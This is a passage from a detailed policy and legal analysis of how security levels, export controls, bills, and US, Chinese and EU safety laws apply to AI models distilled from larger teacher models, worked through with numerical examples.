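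For misuse risks, the company now recommends Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the update. But the framework lets the company choose a different level if, for example, that matches what others apply to similar models. The company can also release the weights of a model above a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

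The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the one that names distilled models. It too sets safeguards by tested capability, and the deployments it covers include distilled models that are unexpectedly more capable. An earlier model's assessment therefore seems to be good enough for the student unless the student turns out to be more capable than expected. This is convenient, but a developer who relies on it needs to run at least a quick test of the student's capabilities.

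None of the three sets the security level by training scale, though Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fourfold increase in effective computing power as one trigger for testing again. The student in the running example would fall far below that threshold, because its distillation took a tiny fraction of the operations used to train its base.

Testing a single model can't show whether one of the thresholds has been met. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. On November 10, 2026, the company announced in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the safety document for the company's newest model, dated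 a day earlier, says that the model probably had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the filing is about the company's research as a whole. But a developer with a rule like this can't determine whether it covers a 32-billion-parameter student by testing that student.

### Labelling by source

Under labelling by source, the student keeps the teacher's security level until somebody with authority lowers it. Governments have long handled secrets this way. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, defines derivative classification as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form information that is already classified" and marking the new material to match the source.

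An analyst who summarises a secret report must mark the summary secret. The analyst doesn't need the authority to classify anything, because the official who classified the report has already made that decision, and the analyst cannot reverse it. An analyst who draws on several sources must keep the longest period of secrecy among them and list every source. In information-flow control terms, the analyst computes a join and writes a lineage record.

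The order is more precise than the plain join rule, though, because it applies to information rather than whole documents. Officials normally mark each paragraph of a classified document separately, so a summary of the unclassified paragraphs in a secret report can stay unclassified. Weights have no paragraphs to mark separately. Suppose an agency trains a teacher on secret reports, has it translate restaurant menus, and trains a student on the translations. The translations restate nothing secret as far as any reader can tell, but nobody can confirm by reading the student's 32 billion weights that they hold nothing secret either. The agency would have to mark the whole file at the level of the reports or find other evidence that it contains nothing secret.

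The order offers one answer to the aggregation problem by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. It also requires an official who classifies something for the first time and has significant doubt about the level to choose the lower one. That rule makes sense in a bureaucracy that tends to classify too much, but it is a poor default for weights. A developer can tighten security around a file later but can't recall a stolen one.

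The order covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that is produced for it, so it doesn't normally apply to a company's commercial teacher. The company can still copy the order's method of labelling by source, which works from the moment training starts and needs only a lineage record. The method also covers skills that nobody thought to test for, and a team that wants to publish its student can't get round it by choosing easy test questions.

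Its best-known fault is overprotection, as with the student trained on menus, but it can also set the level too low. If the teacher's level is wrong, every student inherits the mistake. The student may also become more capable than its teacher in some field, because its base model already knew a lot about the subject or because the developer trained it further. Neither the teacher's level nor the base model's would then be strict enough.

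### Labelling by content

Labelling by content means testing the student and guarding it according to what it can do. This fits the purpose of the security better, since the damage a thief could do depends on the model's abilities, not on which model it was distilled from. It avoids restricting harmless students, works when the lineage is unknown, and can catch a student that has become more dangerous than its teacher.

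The test for the security level has to measure the student's total ability, whereas the useful comparison for lifting the *guarded* label was between the student and an undistilled control. The security level depends on whether a thief could get a skill elsewhere, not on whether the skill came from the teacher or the base. If the published base finds software flaws as well as the student does, guarding the student doesn't keep that skill from anyone. RAND makes the same point about released models: once the weights are public, securing particular copies no longer has any value. Classification works differently, since a leak doesn't by itself declassify anything under Executive Order 13526.

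Content labels tend to err towards too little protection, because tests can miss a model's abilities but seldom detect ones it lacks. Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may work much harder to draw out a model's abilities than the company does to test for them. It concludes that its evaluations must be conservative, so it sets alert thresholds meant to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level.

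Well-informed evaluators can also disagree about the same model. METR, an independent evaluator, wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with access to a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer who sets security by threshold alone would have to take a side in that dispute before deciding how much protection is needed.

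Tests of dangerous skills also don't measure whether a student model will reveal ordinary secrets. A student with no skills useful to an attacker may still reproduce a client's source code.

### Using both

RAND's suggestion of protecting unassessed models by default points to a workable combination, in which the source sets the starting level and tests can change it:

1. The student starts at the teacher's level, including every copy and every intermediate version saved during training.
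2. If the developer wants a lower level, people outside the student's team test it in each dangerous field. They judge it by the upper limit of its estimated ability and leave a margin below each threshold.
3. The new level is the highest that any of the fields requires. It can't be lower than the level required by private data the student may hold, or by company-wide rules that no test of the student can settle.
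4. If a test shows that the student needs more protection than the teacher, the level rises at once, without anyone's approval.
5. Further training cancels the result and puts the student back at its starting level. If the teacher's level rises, somebody reviews the student again.

The main benefit is that most students never need the test. Suppose a company trains 100 students, five of which have learned the guarded skill, and its test detects the skill in 90% of those five. If the company tests all 100 and sets their security levels by the results, it will give too low a level to 0.5 students on average (5 × 10%). If it tests only the 20 it wants to ship, and these are no more likely than the rest to have the skill, the average falls to 0.1. The other 80 stay behind strong security, most of them needlessly, but this may matter very little for research models that nobody wanted to ship.

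A high security level is harder to maintain when staff need the student every day or when it has to run on customers' own machines. The developer can't enforce any security level on customers' machines, so choosing a level for such a student means deciding whether to ship it.

### The student in variant A

Suppose the developer in variant A has tested the teacher and an early version of the student, and has worked out what level each field calls for. The student matches the teacher at finding software flaws and is weak at everything else. (The levels are invented.)

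| Field | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | SL3 | SL3 |
| Designing biological weapons | SL4 | SL1 |
| Manipulating people | SL2 | SL1 |
| **Level for the weights** | **SL4** | **SL3** |

The student would stay at SL4 if its level were based on its teacher, but its own capabilities require only SL3, so the tests support lowering it by one level. The highest result among the three fields has to set the level, because an average would make the student look harmless. If finding flaws had been the skill that put the teacher at SL4, the student would need SL4 too, even though it is a thirtieth of the teacher's size and fails at most other tasks. A small specialized model can need as much protection as its teacher, and it is easier to steal.

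The student also trained on prompts from the company's private code, so its weights need at least the security level the company requires for that code. If that minimum is SL2, it doesn't change this student's level. It would matter for a student trained on menus, whose skills might require only SL1.

The training file needs at least the same security level as the student's weights, because anyone who steals it can download the same published base model and repeat the distillation. The file contains the teacher's 2 billion tokens of answers, which take up about 8 gigabytes as plain text, a quarter of the size of the student. Repeating the distillation takes about 3.8×10²⁰ operations. Eight processors, each doing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about a day and a half. If the developer also saved the teacher's probabilities, that file may need a higher level, because a thief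 could use it to train a better student.

### Distillation goes around the guarded file

No security level for the weights stops the outsider in variant B. CNAS argued in its June 2026 paper that American companies have spent heavily on cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes to protect their weights, but distillation gets around those defences because it "does not require access to the model's weights". The provider's own machines load the weights, compute the answers and send them out as part of normal service. A provider at SL5 that sells answers to the public gives a distiller the same text as a provider at SL1.

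CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. That is about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, far longer than an ordinary answer but possible if many were long coding sessions. The 400 billion figure is not far below the 480 billion tokens at which text could in principle hold as many bits as the running example's teacher.

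CNAS adds that even a third of the total would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for one stage of training R1. The cited figures show a smaller difference. A third of Lambert's range is 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is about 8 to 21 times as much and still plenty for training.

Distillation also keeps up with new releases, whereas a thief has to break in again to get a new model's weights. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The gains also spread to other developers, who can freely distil any student model whose maker publishes its weights.

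### What this means for spending on weight security

If a rival can get some of a model's value by buying answers, guarding the weights protects only the rest. As a rough formula:

benefit of weight security = fall in the chance of theft × (value of the weights to a thief − value available through distillation)

Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion to a rival, who could get $250 million of that value through distillation instead. If better security cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 2%, its benefit is 8% of the remaining $750 million, or $60 million. Without distillation, the benefit would be $80 million. If distillation provided 90% of the value, the benefit would be only $8 million. How much to spend on security therefore depends on the share of the value that distillation provides, which nobody has measured for a frontier model.

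The share is probably well below 90%. Toner points out that a rival that steals a model's weights avoids needing the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into the model. Distillation saves the rival only part of that. A thief can also distil the stolen teacher without quotas or filters, and with access to its full reasoning and probabilities, so theft also allows the best possible distillation.

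The share also differs from skill to skill. Weight security adds least for coding help, because providers sell it to almost anyone and the defences tested so far have done little to keep it from a student model. Strong weight security is worth most for skills that a provider refuses to sell, such as help with biological weapons. The provider's filters withhold most of that help, so a distiller gets little of it through the interface, but someone who steals the weights gets all of it and can train away the refusals.

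That holds only if the filters work. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in 2025, it reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded help with such weapons through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through stolen weights. To reduce that danger, extra money may do more good if spent on the filters than on securing the weights.

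Toner lists three recent thefts that didn't involve distillation or, as far as is known, a model's weights: internal messages at OpenAI about how it develops its technology, files on Google's AI chips, and four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American companies. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that research secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are spread over code, documents and people's heads, and a thief can pick some of them up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

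Toner therefore warns against moving resources from these threats to distillation alone, and prefers measures that help against several at once, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and monitoring for misuse. CNAS similarly wants American AI companies to exchange digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts, as technology companies already do with terrorist content, so that several providers can recognise the same campaign without showing each other their customers' text. Neither proposal would replace security for the weights, because someone who steals the file, unlike the outsider in variant B, no longer has to query a provider that may be watching.

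## Checking export controls

Export rules limit where a company may send a model's weights, so it can break the law by copying them to its own office abroad, even if it keeps them secure. The United States wrote a rule for model weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. The rule is still useful to examine because it specified when a distilled model should be restricted on account of the model it was distilled from.

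### How export law passes restrictions on

Export lawyers faced this problem long before distillation. If a foreign company builds an American part into its own product, whether American law still governs the product depends on which rule applies.

Under the de minimis rule, American export rules apply to a foreign product only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries. If a foreign drone costs $10,000 and contains $2,000 worth of controlled American parts, or 20% of its value, its maker can send it to most of the world without American permission, but not to Iran. The join rule has no such minimum, so a single controlled part would restrict the drone everywhere.

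Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad can fall under American export controls if its maker used certain American technology, or a factory that depends on it, even if the product contains nothing American. In 2020 the US government used a rule of this kind to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. Like the join rule, the foreign direct product rule covers influence as well as content, but it applies only to listed tools and products and normally extends only one step.

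The see-through rule for arms is the strictest. An American part on the arms list stays under control inside a foreign or civilian product, whatever its share of the value. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million over exports of airliners whose instruments contained a small gyroscope chip on that list. The rule is close to a plain join, in which a product inherits every restriction on its parts, except that only the arms-list restriction carries over.

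Distillation doesn't fit any of these rules neatly. The student contains none of the teacher's parameters, so it is unclear what would count as "content". If the teacher's answers count, their share depends on how it is measured. In the running example, they account for 0.013% of the training operations, but perhaps for most of what makes the student more useful than its published base. The direct product rule fits better, since the distiller uses the teacher much as a factory uses a machine, but someone would first have to add the teacher to a list of controlled tools.

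### The 2025 control on model weights

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists controlled goods and technology, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse unless the destination was one of 18 close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in those places or in the United States could often use an exception to the licence requirement.

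The bureau chose training operations because it thought they were a reasonable proxy for performance, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The count included pre-training and every later stage, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating the training data. For a simple network, the entry counts two operations per parameter for each forward pass and four for each backward pass, which gives the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter used for the figures in the running example.

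By that count the teacher, at 4×10²⁶ operations, was over the threshold. Three exclusions could still have freed a model:

- **Published weights.** The entry did not cover them at all. The bureau judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.
- **Models built on published weights.** Anyone could train a published model further, as long as the extra training took no more than 2.5×10²⁵ operations or 25% of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gives the first number as 2×10²⁵. The entry's own number looks like the intended one, since it is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶.
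- **Models behind the best published one.** The benchmark figure was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published model. A closed model trained with fewer operations was free, because nobody would bother to divert it when a better one was available to download. The figure could rise as published models improved, but it did not fall when training became more efficient.

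A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad on listed advanced chips that were subject to American rules. A note in the rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), kept foreign-made weights covered after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the numbers at lower precision), even if the extra training was done on other chips. The note would not have covered a distilled student, because a student is not an altered copy of its teacher.

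### When the teacher's training counts

A technical note on synthetic data at the end of the entry comes close to a rule about distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involve unpublished data generated by a single other model, the operations used to generate that data count towards the total. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, the operations used to train it count too.

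The note closes some obvious gaps. Different versions of one model count as the same model. If several closed models wrote the data, the total includes the training of only the largest, much as a join of simple levels gives the highest one. Along a chain of models, no operation counts twice. If model A helped train B and C, and both helped train D, then D's total includes A's training once.

This is a de minimis rule based on training operations instead of value. It is looser than the join in other ways too. A model used only to filter the data probably wouldn't count, because filtering would be part of "curation", although the join would pass on its label. Chatbot answers on public web pages also wouldn't count if they met the legal definition of published data, which avoids much of the label creep that web text would otherwise cause.

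The effect on a student depends heavily on how its developer trained it. All three students below have 32 billion parameters and the same teacher, and none of the teacher's answers are public:

| Student | Share of training on the teacher's answers | Operations that count | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example: published base, then 2 billion tokens | 0.013% | 2.9×10²⁴ | No |
| Same base, then 2 trillion tokens | 11.8% | about 4.1×10²⁶ | Yes |
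| Random starting weights, then 2 billion tokens | 100% | about 4.0×10²⁶ | Yes |

The student in the running example falls outside the control in both variants. Its own total is about a thirty-fifth of the threshold, and the teacher's training doesn't count because the answers make up far less than 10% of the work. The distillation would have needed about 1.7 trillion tokens, more than 800 times as many as it used, to exceed 10%. The student is also excluded for a second reason, because its extra training used only 1/65,000 of the allowance for models built on published weights.

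The entry defines "operations" to include pre-training, so the answers' share should be calculated from all the operations, including those that went into the base model. One could argue that only the distillation run matters, in which case the answers' share would be 100%, but that would leave out pre-training.

The second student is harder to classify because the entry does not make clear whether the teacher's operations count as extra training. The student's own extra training took only 3.8×10²³ operations, well within the allowance for a model built on published weights. If the teacher's operations count too, the total is far over the allowance.

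The third student shows that a model's operation count can be a very poor measure of its abilities. The student would perform poorly, because two billion tokens are far too few to train 32 billion parameters from scratch. Eight processors could train it in about a day and a half. Yet it would have inherited the teacher's 4×10²⁶ operations and needed a licence for export almost anywhere. The exclusion for weaker models might not have covered it, because that also compared operation counts rather than abilities. The direct product rule would still have applied if the maker had been abroad and used listed chips. Publishing the weights would have ended the control at once.

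### The open interface

The framework put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an interface. The bureau wanted people around the world to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. A customer in a country that could not have received the teacher's weights could therefore still have bought the teacher's answers from a willing provider.

The bureau reasoned that adversaries without the weights could not train their own model unless they had thousands of advanced chips. That is a fair description of training a frontier model from scratch, but it is less convincing when someone starts from a published base model, as the student's maker does in the running example.

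The framework did address weights leaking through interfaces. Some facilities abroad that stored controlled weights had to review how much data each interface could send out. Any interface that could release the whole file within six months had to be narrow and secured against extraction. For the one-terabyte teacher, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. The outsider's 8 gigabytes of text, spread over the same six months, come to half a kilobyte a second, so a limit designed to catch someone copying the file would be unlikely to catch a distiller.

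### Removing the weights rule and controlling chips

Exporters were supposed to start complying with the framework on May 15, 2025. That month the new administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, which left companies unsure how much of the framework still mattered. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed the entry along with most of the framework, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

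The new rule controls access to computing by companies that are based in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, and that rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This measure combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. The rule counts linked data centres together and also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

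This control has no de minimis level, so a listed American chip stays under it even inside a foreign server. Morrison Foerster compares this to a see-through rule. Chips therefore now carry something close to a join label. Model weights no longer have an entry on the control list.

The change does little to restrict distillation. The distillation in the running example can be done on eight H100s, about 1% of the limit. A cluster at the limit could train the example's 32-billion-parameter base in under four months, but nobody needs to, since the base is free to download. The limit matters more to a company that wants to train its own large base or run a student for millions of users. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as closing a loophole in the limits on chip shipments and doesn't mention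 model weights.

Washington can also control a model through an order addressed to a particular company. In July 2026, the Shenzhen trade-law bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had revoked an export-control order on Anthropic's core models. Anyone who wants to send weights abroad should therefore check for such orders as well as for entries on the general list.

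### What still applies to a student

A model that no longer has its own entry still can't be exported freely, because American export rules restrict dealings with embargoed countries, weapons programmes and certain foreign companies even for technology without an entry. In variant A, an American developer has to check where the student is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. It would have to make the same checks for any unpublished model, whatever its teacher and whether or not it was distilled.

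In variant B, a foreign outsider has a student model that was made abroad and contains none of the teacher's weights. With 4E091 gone, the direct product rule for weights no longer applies to anything. If the outsider publishes the student, American export rules generally don't restrict the published file. The outsider may still have broken the provider's terms.

The US government can instead act against whoever made the distilled model. The Entity List names foreign companies and people who may not receive American goods or technology without a licence. Listing a distiller would make it harder for the company to get chips and software, but it would not stop Americans from downloading the company's models, because the list restricts only what the company receives. Z.AI, one of the six companies in the September 2026 advisory, has been on the list since January 2025 for allegedly helping the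 Chinese military, and it has continued to publish models.

As of mid-October 2026, the government had put no company on the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Pressure to do so was growing. That month, *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, argued that the administration already had several tools it could use. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) includes a recommendation to "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

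### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress is considering a bill that would make such listings more likely. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on April 15, 2026. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it.

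As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The person doing it must also have done at least one of the following:

1. got round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
2. used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
3. broken terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to train other models.

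Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as a high volume of queries, a focus on particular skills, coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Training that complies with the provider's terms is not an attack.

The State Department would have 180 days to assess who had carried out such attacks, and would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A government committee would then have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, but only for attacks made after the assessment was complete. For earlier attacks, the president could impose sanctions that block a company's property and forbid Americans to deal in it. These sanctions would go further than the Entity List, and might stop an American business from paying for a licence to the student. It is much less clear how they would affect weights that anyone can download for free.

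All of this applies to the attacker. Suppose a German and an American each make the student in variant B and break terms of the kind the bill describes. The German would count as an "entity of concern", because the definition includes any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, but the American would not, even if their students were identical. The bill's penalties don't depend on how much either student learned, and even an unsuccessful attempt could make the German an entity of concern.

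Supporters see the bill as a complement to chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says it would close a loophole that lets China distil American models instead of training its own. This is partly plausible. A rival that can buy a model's answers needs fewer chips to develop some skills, but it still needs chips to train a base model and serve its users.

Critics worry about the third item on the list because terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often, so a provider could widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan, sets out a narrower definition that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Under that definition, an outsider who used a real name and a single account would have broken a contract but would not count as an attacker.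 The report also relays concern that the public list could rest on AI companies' disclosures rather than independently checked evidence, and calls for a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. That request seems modest given the problems with dates in the September advisory.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China published its own proposal, a draft revision of its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft adds 14 technologies to the prohibited part and 26 to the restricted part, and 23 of the 40 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

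The prohibited part would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. This restriction is based on lineage, but the lineage starts with the data rather than with another model. Suppose a Chinese company trains a teacher on such data and distils it into a student, which receives only the teacher's answers, not the data. The wording reported by Global Times leaves open whether the student was "trained with" the data. Under the join rule it was, and the membership tests on students give that view some support.

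Whether a model falls under the restricted part of China's proposed export controls depends on how good it is. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft targets the highest-ranked models. If the test uses a distilled model's own ranking, a weak student of a top-ranked teacher would presumably not be restricted, while a strong student of an unrestricted teacher might be.

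AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through an interface, which the American framework also leaves uncontrolled. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. A foreign company could thus distil a restricted Chinese model by buying its answers, as American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing with American models.

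Beijing has begun to apply some oversight. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the immediate effect was mainly to establish that such releases go through the state.

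### Should export rules follow lineage?

There is a good case for counting the teacher's training operations toward the student's total. A threshold on training operations is based on the assumption that ability comes from computing, and distillation lets a student benefit from the computing used to train its teacher. A rule that counts only the student's own operations will therefore miss some capable students. Counting the teacher's operations corrects for this, and it can be applied before anyone has found out what the student can do. Export law has long applied similar reasoning to new products made with controlled parts or tools.

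It is hard to choose how much teaching should bring a student under the control. Counting any amount leads to label creep, but counting only a large share misses a student that learned the one skill that matters from a few answers. The 10% threshold in 4E091 is also easy to avoid. The maker of the third student in the table could train it on another 18 billion tokens of published text, which would lower the teacher's share to exactly 10% and free the student from the control. The same eight processors could do this extra training in about 12 days, and it would probably improve the student.

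Enforcement would be harder still. An inspector with the training records can work out whether the share was 9% or 11%, but no test of a finished model is nearly that precise. A lineage rule would therefore bind developers who keep honest records and could show them to an inspector, such as the developer in variant A. It would have much less effect on the company its supporters have in mind, a foreign one that hides its queries behind resellers.

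Distilled models with published weights raise another problem. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. If a restriction followed a distilled model into everything built on it, a small company in Ohio might need an export licence for a customer-service model because a developer two steps earlier had distilled a restricted model. The company would have had no part in the distillation and might have had no way to learn about it.

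For these reasons, lineage makes more sense as a trigger for testing than as a ground for refusing a licence. A rule could require developers who distil a controlled teacher to record the fact and test the student before sending its weights abroad. The menu translator could then be exported after a test, but a student that had learned to find software flaws would not be exempt merely because its training used little compute. The rule would still miss distillers abroad who ignore it. Penalties for fraudulent access are more realistic against them than a label on the student, because the provider's account records can supply evidence of the fraud even when nobody can prove what the student learned.

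## Checking safety laws, licences and terms of service

A distilled model that can be exported freely can still be subject to a safety law at home, or to a licence or contract for one of the models used to make it. Lawmakers have mostly declined to extend safety laws to models because they were distilled from a covered model. Some private licences do extend to distilled models, but a provider's terms of service usually don't bind someone who later receives the distilled model and never accepted those terms.

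### New York's clause on distilled models

New York came close to having a safety law that named distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers that they would soon amend it. The original text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either of the following:

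1. a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million;
2. a model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

Compute cost meant the cost of the computing in the model's "final training run" at average published US cloud prices. If an H100 processor rents for $2.50 an hour and does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the teacher in the running example cost about $700 million to train, which makes it a frontier model. On the same assumptions, the distillation run cost about $670, and training the published base cost about $5 million, almost exactly the threshold.

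Whether the student is covered therefore depends on which of those sums counts. The word "final" suggests counting only the distillation run, which came last and is the only training the student's maker paid for. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, similarly describes the $5 million as money spent on distilling. But the clause refers to the compute cost for the distilled model, and nobody can train a useful 32-billion-parameter model for $670. If "final" was meant only to exclude failed and experimental runs, the cost of training the base model counts too. The student would then be covered if an H100 rented for $2.60 an hour, but not if it rented for $2.40.

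Neither reading works well. If only spending on the distillation counts, the student's maker would have to train it on about 15 trillion of the teacher's tokens to reach $5 million. An outsider would pay $150 million for those tokens at $10 per million, so the clause would hardly ever have applied to anyone but the teacher's own developer. If the cost of the base model counts too, whether the clause applied would depend on how expensive the base was, which has nothing to do with what the student learned from the teacher.

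The definition of distillation was also narrow. The teacher had to be larger than the student, and the student had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student that is good only at coding may not meet the second condition. The clause also covered only one generation, because a student of a student was not distilled from a model of the first kind.

The Act's duties, such as publishing a safety protocol and reporting incidents within 72 hours, applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The outsider in variant B would have had no duties however the Act was read. The developer in variant A already had these duties because of the teacher, and the clause might have extended them to cover the student.

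Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The amended Act no longer contains the distillation clause. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that most of the changes bring the Act into line with California's law. Lawmakers therefore seem to have dropped the clause to make the laws more uniform, not because they had concluded that distilled models were harmless.

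### What American safety laws count now

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. The amended New York definition, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is nearly identical.

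The student's total is still 2.9×10²⁴ operations, because neither law mentions the operations used to train a teacher. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use other developers' models, including through an interface, are not frontier developers. The outsider in variant B also trains its own model, but that model is far too small to count as a frontier model.

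Variant A may offer a way round this. Both laws require large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and distilling the teacher is arguably one such use. However, the laws define a catastrophic risk as one involving an incident in which a frontier model does something dangerous, so harm done by the student alone probably falls outside the definition.

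SB 53's definitions may change, as California's Department of Technology has to review them by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The legislature also wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future. The department could recommend a distillation clause, but it has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. That would be difficult under a distillation clause, because the available tests for an undisclosed teacher are unreliable.

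An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated derivatives of large models. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list what the bill counted as a derivative:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy changed after training in some way other than fine-tuning;
- a copy fine-tuned with less than 3×10²⁵ operations;
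- a copy combined with other software.

They suggest that the second item could have included distillation. That seems doubtful, because every item on the list starts with a copy and distillation doesn't copy the teacher. The student in the running example is a modified copy of its published base, which was too small for the bill to cover.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count these operations. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

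Someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third as many operations as the original training. The distillation in the running example took 1/7,500 as many operations as the base model's training, so neither maker becomes a provider under this test. If one of them had modified a systemic-risk model and exceeded the one-third threshold, the new model would also have been presumed to pose systemic risk.

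For the 10²⁵ threshold, the guidelines treat the student's ancestors differently:

| What went into the student | Does it count? | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the published base | Yes, because the student uses its weights | 2.9×10²⁴ |
| The distillation run | Yes | 3.8×10²⁰ |
| Generating the teacher's answers | Yes, unless the answers are publicly accessible | about 4×10²¹ |
| Training the teacher | No | 4×10²⁶ |

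The computing figure for generating the answers assumes two operations per parameter for each token. Generating the answers took ten times as much computing as training on them, and the guidelines also count answers that the maker discarded. The outsider can't calculate this figure because the provider hasn't revealed the teacher's size. The missing figure hardly matters here, since the answers add about 0.1% to the total and the guidelines allow an error of 30%.

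Under EU rules, a student model's compute total includes the operations used to produce its weights, but not those used to train its teacher. The US export control entry 4E091 could have counted both. The Commission can still bring a very capable student under the stricter EU duties by designating it as posing systemic risk, even if its compute is below the threshold.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to July 18, 2026, exactly a year after the date printed on them. This may be a mistake, but a developer should check for a newer version, especially because a regulation amending the AI Act began to apply on July 27, 2026.

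### Two proposals for counting the teacher

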